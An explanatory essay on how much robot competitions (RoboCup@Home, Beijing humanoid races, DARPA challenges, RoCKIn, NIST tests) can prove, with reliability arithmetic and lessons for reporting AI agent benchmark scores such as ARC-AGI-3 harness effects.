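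The two groups also disagree about 2014. Iocchi and colleagues see a large improvement that warranted harder rules. Matamoros and colleagues report that the organisers had noticed a general decline by 2013, even in tasks they considered nearly solved, and that most robots did badly in a test of basic skills introduced in 2014. Both accounts can be true, since the best score for each ability may come from a different robot. In 2014, the best scores averaged 75% across the nine abilities, but the finalists' average was 38%.

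### Do teams tune their robots to the rules?

Anderson and colleagues had complained that rescue teams built robots for the exact panels in the arena. The organisers of RoboCup@Home shared this concern, so they changed their tests every year and kept the layout of the apartment secret until the teams arrived.

Scores in three tests fell sharply when the organisers made the conditions harder. In 2009 the finalists averaged 92% for mapping in a mock supermarket inside the competition arena. In 2010 the organisers moved the test to a real shop, and the average fell to 10%. Object recognition scores also collapsed that year, when the organisers enlarged the set of ten known objects and moved some handling tasks to unfamiliar places. The best score for person tracking had been 100% for four years, even as the person to follow changed from someone the team chose, wearing special markers, to a stranger.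 It fell to 62% in 2012, when the test moved into a crowd.

Scores may fall after a rule change because teams had tuned their robots to the old test, but also because the new test is harder. To separate the two effects, the organisers would have to run the same robots on both versions. Iocchi and colleagues describe a yearly speech-translation contest that retests systems on material from earlier years for this reason. RoboCup@Home had no equivalent, and they acknowledge that they could not tell how much a team had improved independently of changes in the tests. Still, a fall from 92% to 10% when robots left the arena makes it hard to believe that the earlier scores measured general mapping ability.

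Teams kept tuning their strategy to the points even after the tests changed. From 2015, organisers measured single abilities in separate tests, ran each three times and averaged the best two results. Scores rose in 2016, and Matamoros and colleagues credit the new tests with showing teams their weaknesses. But in the later, harder stage, new rules also let robots receive help or skip some steps. Teams collected the easy points and ignored new challenges such as pouring a drink or describing an unfamiliar object, even when the organisers increased the reward. Teams were much less frustrated and spectators had more to watch, but the organisers learned little about the new tasks. In 2017 the organisers made several tasks harder and split the competition into three leagues, which drew experienced teams away from the original one. Scores fell to among the lowest in its history. RoboCup's website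 for the 2025 event still describes the setting as a realistic, non-standardised home.

B-Human's move to a new robot in 2026 is evidence that years of changing rules can also produce software that is not narrowly tuned. The team's methods for locating players and planning passes worked on a larger robot, on several sizes of field and with different numbers of players. However, the task was still soccer on a flat field with familiar markings, and the team tested its localisation only by informally comparing recordings with match videos.

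## The Beijing humanoid robot races and games of 2025 and 2026

Beijing has held two humanoid robot half marathons, in April 2025 and April 2026, and two World Humanoid Robot Games, in August of the same years. RoboCup bars people from directing soccer robots during a match, but the organisers of Beijing's races let teams choose between steering their robots by remote control and having them navigate on their own. Both kinds of robot ran in the same races, and from August 2025 a formula adjusted the times so that they could share one ranking.

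### Twenty teams in April 2025

On 19 April 2025, two-legged robots from 20 teams started a 21.1-kilometre race in Beijing's E-Town district. A divider separated them from the human runners. Tiangong Ultra, a 1.8-metre robot from a Beijing company, won in 2 hours 40 minutes 42 seconds.

Bloomberg's *China’s first robot marathon runners trip, emit smoke, fall apart* (2025) reports that four of the 21 robots in the 2025 race finished within the four-hour limit. One robot fell at the starting line, another lost its head, and a third collapsed and broke into pieces. Smithsonian magazine's *A Humanoid Robot Just Beat the Human World Record* (2026) reports six finishers, perhaps because it includes two that finished after the limit.

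According to Beijing Municipal Government's *Insider Details of Humanoid Robot Marathon Regulations Unveiled* (2025), the organisers advised teams to use one robot and one battery for the whole race. They allowed battery swaps because running fast uses a lot of power, and backup robots in case of problems such as strong wind. TechNode's *Beijing hosts world's first half marathon for humanoid robots* (2025) reports that Tiangong Ultra had three battery changes, so each battery lasted about 40 minutes on average. If a team used a backup robot, its finishing time combined the running of more than one robot.

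The rules allowed remote control, full autonomy or a mixture, and ranked all the robots together. Newsday's *No sweat* (2025) describes navigators, operators and engineers supporting the robots along the course, and engineers ran beside Tiangong Ultra as it crossed the finish line. The result therefore shows what robots and their helpers could do together, but not how much of the work the software did.

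It can also be hard to assign blame for a fall. The robot that fell at the start was a G1 made by Unitree, one of China's largest humanoid makers. Unitree said that it had not entered the race and that another team had mishandled the robot. That may be true, but Unitree also had an interest in protecting its product's reputation.

### One ranking for steered and autonomous robots

More than 500 robots competed at the first World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2025. People operated the Unitree H1 robots that won the 400 metres in 1:28.03 and the 1,500 metres in 6:34.40, according to The Robot Report. All About Industries' *How humanoid robots performed at the first World Games* reports that the runner-up in the 1,500 metres ran fully autonomously and that most of the other robots at the Games still used remote control.

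The organisers multiplied an autonomous robot's time by 0.8 and left a remotely controlled robot's time unchanged, and this rule decided the 100 metres. Science and Technology Daily's *Humanoid Robots Sprint in Beijing* (2025) gives 21.50 seconds for the winner, Tiangong Ultra, which ran autonomously, and 22.08 and 24.53 seconds for two remotely controlled H1s. The Robot Report says that the winner physically finished third, so 21.50 seconds must be its adjusted time. Its actual time was then 21.50 ÷ 0.8, or about 26.9 seconds, slower than both H1s.

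The size of the adjustment determined which medal Tiangong Ultra won:

| Factor for autonomous robots | Tiangong Ultra's adjusted time | Place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no adjustment) | 26.88 s | 3rd |
| 0.9 | 24.19 s | 2nd |
| 0.85 | 22.84 s | 2nd |
| 0.8 (actual rule) | 21.50 s | 1st |

Any factor above about 0.82 would have given the gold medal to an H1.

For the second half marathon, in April 2026, the organisers adjusted the remotely controlled robots' times instead. 孙, in *2026北京亦庄人形机器人半程马拉松将实现人机共跑*, reported the planned rules almost four months before the race. An autonomous robot's result was its running time plus any penalties. For a remotely controlled robot, the organisers multiplied the running time by 1.2 before adding penalties. Operators had to stay in their vehicles unless they had a good reason to get out, and nobody could follow a robot on foot.

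The adjustment again decided the winner. AP's *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026) reports that a remotely controlled robot from the phone maker Honor finished first, in 48 minutes 19 seconds. Multiplied by 1.2, its time becomes 57 minutes 59 seconds. Another Honor robot, Lightning, navigated autonomously and won in 50 minutes 26 seconds. Two more autonomous Honor robots took about 51 and 53 minutes, so the fastest robot could rank no higher than fourth. If neither Lightning nor the remotely controlled robot had penalties, any factor above about 1.044 was enough to put Lightning ahead.

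Multiplying autonomous times by 0.8 is the same as multiplying remote times by 1.25, so the two rules are almost equally strong. In the 2025 sprint, the autonomous robot was 22% slower than the fastest remotely controlled one, but in the 2026 half marathon the gap was only 4%. These percentages do not isolate the effect of autonomy on speed, because the robots differed and the rule may have drawn the best teams into the autonomous group. China Daily (2026) reports that about 40% of teams chose autonomous navigation to get better results. The rule thus succeeded in encouraging autonomy, which RoboCup Rescue had tried and failed to do with bonus points.

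Sorting robots into two categories is a crude measure of autonomy, because a team receives the same penalty whether its operator corrects the robot's course twice or steers the whole way. Robots in the autonomous group could also receive human help, since the rules permitted intervention in four situations, according to the Chinese news site 环球网. Counting the interventions for each robot would be more informative.

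Beijing Municipal Government's *Who is Winner?* (2026) explains that a judge in a golf cart accompanied each robot and recorded violations, battery changes and penalties, so the organisers may well know how many robots finished. It says that over 100 teams took part but doesn't give the number of finishers. AP mentions one robot that fell at the start and another that bumped into a barrier. The best robots became much faster between 2025 and 2026, but without the number of finishers we don't know how much more reliable the rest of the field became.

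### Faster than people in August 2026

The second Games, in August 2026, had 666 teams and over 2,000 robots. The winning times fell sharply:

| Race | 2025 winner | Control in 2025 | 2026 winner | Control in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half marathon | 2 h 40 min 42 s | Remote or autonomous allowed | 50 min 26 s | Autonomous |
| 100 m | 21.50 s adjusted, about 26.9 s actual | Autonomous | 8.64 s | Unclear |
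| 1,500 m | 6 min 34.40 s | Remote | 2 min 21.64 s | Unclear |

The organisers' publicity treated the adjusted time from 2025 as if it were an actual one. Beijing Municipal Government's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games Underway in Beijing* compares a heat of 9.39 seconds in 2026 with "last year's time" of 21.5 seconds and with Usain Bolt's human record of 9.58. TVB News' *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games wraps up in Beijing* (2026) reports that the record then fell to 8.86 and finally 8.64 seconds. The robot beat Bolt's record if 8.64 seconds is an actual time, but if it is an autonomous robot's time after multiplication by 0.8, the robot took 10.8 seconds and was slower than Bolt.

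The winner of the 1,500 metres beat the human record of 3 minutes 26 seconds whether or not the organisers multiplied its time by 0.8. If they did, its actual time would have been about 2 minutes 57 seconds.

In some events, no human steered the robots. China Daily (2025) reports that robots played five-a-side soccer at the 2025 Games without human intervention, and that a team from Tsinghua University beat a German team 1–0 in the final. Table tennis, new in 2026, required the robot to find the ball, predict its path, choose a shot and play it in real time. Peking University's *PKU-BAAI Team Crowned Champions at World Humanoid Robot Games* (2026) calls it a litmus test of autonomy, although the university was part of the winning team.

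Robots still fell and broke. At the 2025 Games, a robot modelling clothes fell over and workers had to carry it off the runway, according to eWeek's *1st World Humanoid Robot Games*. Robots also ran into each other and their handlers. TVB News describes machines falling apart on the track in 2026.

### What has improved since 2015

Humanoid robots have become much better at running. At the Robotics Challenge finals in 2015, one of the more reliable humanoids took four seconds over each step, while Lightning averaged about 7 metres per second for 50 minutes. The fastest times show this progress even when the robots were remotely controlled. An operator can choose where a robot goes and how fast, but software has to keep it upright, because nobody could place its feet by hand at that speed.

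Endurance has improved too. The robots of 2015 carried enough battery power for an hour, but they spent much of it standing still, and some of their arms shut down when motors overheated. Honor's engineers gave Lightning a liquid-cooling system, which one engineer told AP might later be useful in industry. Teams could change batteries, so a finishing time alone is weak evidence of how long a robot can run on one charge.

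The best evidence that humanoids can now get up after a fall comes from soccer. No two-legged robot that fell in 2015 got up by itself. RoboCup has required some of its humanoids to do so since at least 2017. Falls at running speed are more violent, however, and some robots in Beijing broke apart on impact, so the ability to stand up would not have helped them.

A race does not test most of what a robot would need for useful work. The robots never have to pick anything up, and the organisers decide the goal. The autonomous robots did have to locate themselves, plan a path and avoid moving obstacles on a course with slopes, curves and narrow sections. But the organisers had announced the start, the finish and the kinds of road in December, so teams had months to prepare, whereas teams in the 2005 desert race received the route two hours before the start.

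The Games test some of the abilities that the races don't. The 2026 Games had 21 events based on practical scenarios, including household tasks, factory work and emergency rescue, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games* (2026). The Games also include weightlifting, which tests strength that a fast robot may not have. TVB News reports that the winner lifted 16 kilograms.

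Developers' own tests give more detail about handling objects. In July 2026, Google DeepMind reported results for a humanoid running its Gemini Robotics 2 model. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists success rates of 76.3% for picking things up from a shelf and 45.7% from the floor. With more dexterous hands, the robot unscrewed a light bulb in 92% of attempts but installed one in only 36%. Four months later, DeepMind tested a newer model on more than 200 tasks. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that its success rate rose from 5% to 100% at serving pastries with tongs and from 0% to 40% at folding trousers. Handling is improving quickly, but success still depends heavily on the task.

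### The 96% success rate at Mercedes-Benz

In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Parada (2026) announced that newer model on 10 November as DeepMind's most capable yet for controlling robots. DeepMind had also tried it on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apollo 2, a humanoid made by the American company Apptronik, moved metal brackets from bins of loose parts into containers in the order the line needed them. One DeepMind model kept track of the job, and Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. The robot worked autonomously and succeeded 96% of the time.

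This was a proof of concept, and 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that DeepMind did not disclose how long it lasted, how many attempts it included or how fast the line was moving. These details affect how strong the evidence is. For example, 48 successes in 50 attempts and 9,600 in 10,000 are both 96% success rates, but the second is much stronger evidence.

A success rate also depends on what counts as a success. Suppose a container needs ten brackets. If a robot places each bracket correctly 96% of the time, and errors are independent, it fills only about 66% of containers without a mistake. To fill 96% of containers correctly, it must place about 99.6% of the brackets correctly. Readers also need to know whether a second try after a dropped bracket counted as a success, and whether attempts that the robot declined or a person interrupted counted at all. The success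 rate of Amazon's Vulcan robot, for example, may leave out the requests it passed to people.

Testing in working factories is a strength of the trial. Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that performance improved a lot after a few weeks of additional training and dropped only slightly when the robot moved to the real line. This suggests a small lab-to-field gap, which would be a big change from the Robotics Challenge. But Cardenas was describing his own company's robot, and checking his claim would require the success rates before and after the move. Given the additional training, the 96% was probably measured on a task the robot had practised, so it is weak evidence of how well the robot would handle unfamiliar parts.

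The 96% factory figure and the four finishers out of 21 in the first half marathon do not show that factory work is easier for humanoids than running. The factory figure describes repeated attempts by one type of robot, while the race figure describes single attempts by many teams' robots of varying quality. Comparing them would require the share of attempts each robot completed without human intervention, how long each attempt lasted and how fast the robot worked. Getting that data would mean publishing the judges' records for every robot that started the half marathon and repeating the race with the same robots. It would also mean publishing every factory attempt, including the failures, with the number of brackets per hour and each human intervention.

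## What a score from one or two runs can show

Most results from these competitions rest on one or two attempts by each robot, and the rules differ widely. The table compares the seven cases and, where the rules changed over time, uses a single event or league.

| Competition | Human help during a run | Known beforehand | Attempts that counted | Cost of a rescue | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
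| RoboCup humanoid soccer | None | Rules, field and markings | Several matches | Lost playing time | Goals |
| Grand Challenge, 2005 | None, but DARPA could pause or stop vehicles | Route, two hours before the start | One | No rescue allowed | Fastest time under ten hours |
| Urban Challenge, 2007 | None planned, but DARPA paused vehicles and let one team reset its car | Road map a day or two before, checkpoints five minutes before | One, in three missions | Up to the officials | Time plus penalties for driving offences |
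| Robotics Challenge finals, 2015 | Operators directed the robot throughout | Seven of the eight tasks | Better of two runs | Ten minutes of the hour | One point per task, then time |
| Subterranean Challenge final, 2021 | One operator, who mostly chose areas to explore | Types of object, but not the layout | One run | Loss of the robot, unless it returned to base by itself | One point per object located within 5 metres |
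| Amazon Picking Challenge, 2015 | None | All 25 products, but not their arrangement | One | No penalty in the points scheme | Points per product, minus penalties |
| Beijing half marathon, 2026 | Remote control allowed | Start, finish and types of road, months before | One | Possible time penalty | Time, multiplied by 1.2 for remote control |

No two rows match, so nobody can convert a score from one competition into one from another. For example, after a fall, a team usually lost ten minutes at the Robotics Challenge and the robot in the Subterranean Challenge, but a soccer robot that can stand up by itself loses only a few seconds.

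Rankings within one event are easier to interpret than comparisons between years because all the teams worked under the same rules, though luck and officials' decisions could still affect the results. Comparing different years works only where something stayed the same, such as the vehicle Sandstorm, which ran in both desert races.

One success proves that a robot can do something under the conditions of the test, however the test is scored. Stanley's run in 2005 proved that a driverless car could cover 132 miles of desert, but it is very weak evidence of how often Stanley would have finished if DARPA had run the race twenty times.

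### How much a clean run proves

If a robot attempts eight tasks, as in the Robotics Challenge finals, and succeeds at each independently with probability p, its chance of completing all eight is p⁸. DARPA counted the better of two runs, which raises the chance to 1 − (1 − p⁸)².

| Success rate per task | All eight in one run | All eight in at least one of two runs |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 17% | 31% |
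| 90% | 43% | 68% |
| 95% | 66% | 89% |
| 99% | 92% | 99% |

To complete 90% of its runs without a failure, a robot would need a success rate of about 98.7% on every task.

Counting the better run also favours erratic robots. A robot that completes everything on half its runs and nothing on the others has a 75% chance of a perfect score over two runs. Atkeson and colleagues note that CHIMP, which finished third, had two very different runs, while WARNER, which finished seventh, performed essentially the same way on both days.

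One point separated third place from fourth in that contest. If two identical robots each have a 95% chance of completing any given task and make one run, they will get different scores 48% of the time.

In practice, nobody knows a robot's true failure rate and has to estimate it from results. If a robot fails in a share f of its runs, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for f gives

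f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a robot completes all its runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is the rate above which it would have less than a 5% chance of doing so.

| Runs without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |

WARNER had no falls or resets in its two runs, but a robot that needs rescuing in three runs out of four would still have two clean runs about 6% of the time. Counting WARNER's 16 task attempts instead of its two runs does not help. The upper bound on the risk per task is then 17%, but a robot with that risk on each of eight tasks has a 78% risk over the whole run, about the same as three in four. These are worst cases, and the true rate was probably much lower. Practice runs on a replica course could narrow the range, but only if the replica matched the venue.

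### When failures are not independent

Failures often share a cause. A broken forearm affects every task that needs that arm, and a lost radio link or a hurried operator can spoil several tasks in a row.

When failures share a cause, clean runs can be more likely than the formula gives. For example, if eight tasks each fail in 5% of runs and a single fault causes all the failures, they all occur in the same runs, and 95% of runs are clean. If no two failures occur in the same run, only 60% are clean. Independent failures give 66%, which is near the bottom of the possible range.

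Repeated runs are also less informative when the same causes affect all of them. Thirty climbs of one staircase with one operator on one afternoon provide little evidence about other staircases or operators. If the correlation between the results of any two attempts is 0.1, then 30 attempts give about as precise an estimate of the success rate as 8 independent ones.

A team may also change its robot between runs. The Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition modified its software between its two runs in 2015, so averaging their results would not give the failure rate of either version.

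### RoCKIn's tests of whole tasks and single abilities

RoCKIn, a project the European Commission funded from 2013 to 2015, tried to make robot contests more like experiments. In *Competitions for Benchmarking*, Amigoni, Bastianelli and colleagues (2015) explain that an experiment should be reproducible, meaning that other people can set up the same test and get the same result. It should also be repeatable, meaning that the result holds over many trials, so that chance is an unlikely explanation.

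The first contest took place in Toulouse in November 2014, with seven teams in a mock apartment and three in a mock factory. The task benchmarks tested the whole robot on a job, such as fetching things for "Granny Annie", the apartment's imaginary resident. Referees counted how many of the listed goals the robot achieved. Penalties for errors, such as dropping an object, affected the ranking only among robots that had achieved the same number of goals. A robot that finished the job therefore beat one that did only part of it, however many things it dropped, unless it was disqualified for something such as hitting Granny Annie.

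The functionality benchmarks tested one ability at a time. *RoCKIn and the European Robotics League* (Lima, Nardi and colleagues, 2016) uses grasping as an example. If a robot first has to drive to a table and find an object, it may fail to grasp the object because it parked badly or got the object's position wrong. To test grasping alone, organisers put the robot in a known position and tell it exactly where the object is. But abilities that work well separately may not work well together, so RoCKIn also tested them together.

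The organisers also hoped to calculate how much each ability contributed to a task. They proposed using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members. An ability's share is the amount it raises the score when added, averaged over every possible order of adding the abilities. Suppose a robot scores 20 with navigation alone, 10 with grasping alone and 100 with both. Navigation adds 20 if it comes first and 90 if it comes second, an average of 55. Grasping adds 10 or 80, an average of 45. The method needs a score for every combination of abilities, and four abilities have 16 combinations, but a contest normally tests only the complete robot.

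The Toulouse results show why repetition matters. In the object test, each robot had up to four runs of ten objects, and only its best run counted. The top four teams classified 90%, 80%, 70% and 30% of the objects correctly. But a system that is right 70% of the time has a 48% chance of scoring at least 90% in one of four runs, so the order of the top three could easily be due to luck.

The speech test gives better evidence because Amigoni and colleagues published the results of every run. A Spanish team, UrsusTeam, came first in all four, recognising the action in 62% to 76% of commands. That is unlikely to be luck, whereas different teams came second in different runs. The individual results also show a weakness that is not visible in the ranking. In the third run, UrsusTeam's robot recognised 62% of the actions but only 3% of the details, such as which object to move or where to go.

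Amigoni and colleagues acknowledge that the 2014 data were insufficient to analyze the differences between teams statistically. Only 52 of the 76 runs produced complete recordings, although the share rose from 43% on the first day to 91% on the last.

In 2014 the best run counted, but Lima (2017), in *The RoCKIn Project*, describes a scoring system that averaged several runs to reward consistency. The organisers may have changed the rule for the second contest, in 2015. An average measures reliability better than a best result does, but Lima cautions that repeated runs under the same conditions may not fully test how a robot adapts to the unexpected.

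According to *On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI*, RoCKIn's two kinds of benchmark carried over to the European Robotics League, which began in 2016 and held tournaments at several sites. Each team had to enter at least two tournaments a year, and its best two results counted. Using several sites makes it harder to tune a robot to one room, but the scoring favours teams that can afford to travel to more than two tournaments, because they can discard their worst results.

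### NIST's tests with up to 30 repetitions

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American measurement agency, instead develops tests that each isolate one ability, such as climbing stairs, crossing gravel or reading an eye chart through the robot's camera. The tests are for robots that bomb squads and rescuers use, and the standards organisation ASTM International publishes them. NIST's *Ground Robot Tests* reports more than 50 test methods for ground, air and water robots. The equipment is cheap, much of it plywood, so other laboratories can build copies.

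NIST's *Guide for Evaluating, Purchasing, and Training with Response Robots* describes the procedure. The operator sits out of sight and earshot of the robot and has to rely on its cameras and controls. The robot's developer supplies an expert operator, so the result shows the best performance a buyer can expect. A bomb squad can then give its own operators the same test and express their speed as a percentage of the expert's. This comparison helps separate the robot's limits from the operator's, which the Robotics Challenge could not do. If a robot has some autonomy, testers also record the share of time the operator spends interacting with it.

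The usual goal is to show with 80% confidence that a robot succeeds at least 80% of the time. Testing proceeds in stages:

1. The robot makes ten attempts and passes if it has no failures.
2. Otherwise, it makes ten more and passes if it has no more than one failure in 20.
3. Otherwise, it makes a final ten and passes if it has no more than three failures in 30.

A robot that succeeds exactly 80% of the time has an 11% chance of passing at the first stage, 3% at the second and 6% at the third. In total, it passes about 20% of the time and fails about 80%, which gives the test its 80% confidence level. A robot with a 90% success rate passes about 70% of the time. Good robots can finish after ten attempts, and testers spend more time on doubtful ones.

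Developers can weaken this guarantee by repeating the test. NIST lets them do so as often as necessary, and they can withhold the results of an unsuccessful trial. Every trial after the first must include the full 30 attempts, which reduces the chance that a robot with an 80% success rate will pass to 12%. Even so, such a robot has a 52% chance of passing at least one of five trials. The form records the trial number, so a buyer can see whether the robot passed on its first trial or its fifth.

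An 80% success rate is also a modest standard. NIST's guide includes a sample form with made-up results for a robot climbing stairs. The robot loses a track on one attempt, flips over on another and loses its camera on a third, but still passes with 27 successes out of 30. NIST allows up to ten minutes to repair such a robot at the starting point, with no spare parts except things like tape and cable ties. Buyers can ask for a higher standard if a failure would be dangerous.

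Repeating a test can lead engineers to improve a robot's design. A buyer wanted small reconnaissance robots that soldiers could throw over a wall, so NIST had developers throw theirs over a 2.4-metre wall and then check that the robot could still drive, see and hear. Because the robots had to survive ten or more throws in a row, engineers looked for ways to soften the impact, and some changed the wheels or materials. A single successful throw would have given them much less reason to make changes. NIST reports that the robots the buyer finally received were clearly more capable and reliable than those it first tested.

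Unlike most competition organisers, NIST wants teams to practise on the exact test, and says that its tests are "not intended to surprise anybody". A pass is therefore evidence that a robot is reliable on known equipment, but much weaker evidence that it would be reliable in an unfamiliar building. To address this, NIST puts each robot through 20 to 30 different tests and adds some realistic scenarios. It also tries out new test equipment at robot competitions, where up to 100 trials with many kinds of robot can expose problems with the equipment's design.

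### Five objections to competitions as evidence

The arithmetic supports the complaint that luck decides close rankings, though supporters of competitions can reply that better tournament formats reduce the problem. In *Simulation leagues*, Budden, Wang and colleagues played 28,000 games of simulated soccer between top teams from RoboCup 2012 and 2013 to obtain a reliable ranking. They found that a new format would cut the deviation from this ranking by 75% for one year and 67% for the other. But they could choose the format only because simulation made it practical to play so many games, and in *RoboCup Simulation Leagues* (Budden, Wang and colleagues, 2015) they acknowledge that physical robots alone could not have provided the data.

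Luck does not explain large gaps in score, however. Even in the worst of its ten trials, the robot that won Amazon's 2015 contest scored about twice as many points as the third-place team.

Another objection is that teams build robots for the test. There is strong evidence for this, including the collapse of RoboCup@Home's mapping scores in a real shop. Alessandro Saffiotti and Tijn van der Zant, outside experts who observed RoCKIn, report a similar tendency in the foreword to *RoCKIn* (Lima, Bischoff and colleagues, 2017). Teams preferred programs with a specialised sequence of steps to general planning software, which would have been more flexible but more complex. When a robot failed to grasp an object, it almost always carried on without detecting the error, until the whole task failed.

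As a partial answer, Amigoni and colleagues propose specifying the main features of a test precisely, leaving other details open and repeating it at different sites. If a robot succeeds despite the variation, its ability probably does not depend on one room. This is a good method, but RoCKIn held only two contests, too few to show that it works. Saffiotti and van der Zant recommend longer or repeated tests in which conditions depart from the plan. ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Evaluating Ground Response Robot Endurance Using Reproducible Terrains* (2023) covers length and repetition but not departures from the plan. It has robots run continuously on difficult ground that other laboratories can rebuild.

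Competitions are also public shows, and what entertains an audience may have little to do with the robots' abilities. Atkeson and colleagues complain that the public learned mainly that robots are slow and fall over. The magazine *IEEE Spectrum* made a compilation of falls that had 1.4 million views in its first month, and DARPA's own compilation had 140,000. Amigoni and colleagues, however, regard public appeal as an advantage of competitions.

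Videos of falls do not change the scores, so this objection applies mostly to how people report the results. But making a competition more entertaining can also weaken the evidence, as it did when RoboCup@Home let robots skip difficult steps. Lima passes on an idea that would improve both the show and the evidence. Competitions could publicly display what each robot's software has detected about its progress, such as whether the robot has grasped the cup. Spectators could follow the task more easily, and teams would have to write software that checks for errors.

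Competing teams are not a representative sample of the field. Lima notes that as a competition matures, entering takes more effort, which can keep new teams out. RoCKIn responded with training camps, and the 2014 camp in Rome attracted 19 teams. But the number of teams in the contest rose only from 10 to 12 between 2014 and 2015, and the factory contest had three in both years. The camps may have helped in other ways, since at least three teams new to the relevant RoboCup leagues qualified for RoboCup 2016.

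Selective entry makes a winning score a poor estimate of what the best available robot can do, though it does not affect what the entrants proved they could do. The winner of the first Robotics Challenge event did not enter the finals. Developers can avoid NIST's tests too, but this is easier to see because the robot's record shows an abstention if a developer skips a test or withholds the result. NIST advises buyers to treat an important missing result as a failure.

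Nobody can repeat a competition exactly. At RoCKIn, faults in the wireless network severely affected several robots, so not all teams competed under the same conditions. To compensate, the organisers published detailed plans of the arenas, the robots' sensor recordings and independent measurements of the robots' positions. Other researchers can run their own speech software on the same recordings and compare the results. The recordings are less useful for testing software that controls movement, because a robot that turned left instead of right would have recorded different images.

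Simulated soccer avoids this problem, since researchers can match old and new teams as often as they like. In *Progress in RoboCup Revisited*, Gabel used a large set of such games and found that the level of play was still improving significantly in the 2010s, but much more slowly than in the decade before. With physical robots, organisers can keep the course and rerun the same machine on it. Robinson and colleagues did this for missions with and without an operator, but managed only six runs of each kind.

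## What competition rules offer to tests of AI agents

An AI agent is a software system, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Agents now do work that would take a person hours or days. A reader often cannot tell from an agent's score how much people contributed, whether the model had seen the task before, or whether a second attempt would have produced the same result. Organisers of robotics competitions have been writing rules about these problems for decades.

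### One model with two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of two-dimensional puzzle games without instructions. A model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in one setup and 70.3% in another.

The two setups used different harnesses, the software around a model that supplies its tools, memory, prompts and retries during a test. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, has a standard harness that lets a model carry forward notes it selects, and a "provider adapter" that preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the history when it gets long.

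OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why memory matters. After every action, the official harness discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so the model had to figure out the game again each time. It could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

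OpenAI has an interest in this result, and it advises testers to use its own programming interface. But ARC Prize found a larger gap in its own runs of a later model, GPT-6 Astra. The figures below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, with the cost of each test in brackets.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
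| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

In the standard harness, more reasoning raised the score by 24 points, but with the adapter it made almost no difference. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the model still scored 96.7% with reasoning effort set to none. A researcher who used only one harness would have drawn the wrong general conclusion about whether extra reasoning helps.

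TNW also says that many reports, including its own, wrongly compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Astra's score came from the adapter and Sol's from the standard harness. In the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%. That is still a very large improvement over Sol, but about 37 points smaller than the widely reported one.

There is a reasonable case for either harness. ARC Prize kept its original one generic because a simple harness makes a model's shortcomings easier to see and comparisons fairer. RoboCup's Standard Platform League gave every team the same robot for similar reasons. But a common harness can handicap some models more than others. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with an adapter and 49.8% without, a bigger drop than Astra's, according to Faisal. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the standard ranking with 81.2%. The adapter score is more useful to anyone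 who wants to know a product's best performance. NIST similarly tests robots with expert operators.

Test organisers could combine the two kinds of score using a fixed factor, as the Beijing organisers did for steered and autonomous robots, but the factor might then decide the winner. A separate ranking for each harness, with the cost beside each score, would be better. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* already distinguishes between the two harnesses.

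When the harness and the model change together, it is hard to tell which one caused an improvement. The Remote Labor Index measures how often agents can complete real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings or animations, to a standard a paying client would accept. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that newer models "paired with stronger agent scaffolding" (another name for the harness) raised the best rate from 2.5% to 15.8%. Running the old models in the new harness would show how much of the gain came from each.

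### Human help before and during a run

Before the 2004 desert race, fourteen people at workstations corrected the path that Sandstorm would then follow on its own. The people who build an agent's harness do something similar. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry in ARC Prize's 2026 contest, which banned internet access and limited computing power. The entry played ARC-AGI-3 for nine hours, using a freely available language model on one graphics card, and scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard.

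No person helped during the games, but the preparation was extensive. Frieder compressed the model to fit the hardware and had each agent test its ideas about a game in short bursts of actions. The agent wrote confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts to files, which remained available when its working memory filled up. For one submission, Frieder also trained the model further by trial and error on recordings of earlier attempts. Frieder credits the score to many such choices together. An agent's score partly reflects this kind of engineering, so a test report should describe what people built and how long they had.

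Help during a run is easier to limit, but banning it can penalise good behaviour. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the research firm SemiAnalysis as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 37.6% on the alignment part of GDPx, a set of professional tasks, some of them in healthcare and insurance. That was four times the previous best. Much of the gain came from asking for permission before acting and from not leaking personal data. A rule that deducted points for every question would have penalised part of this improvement.

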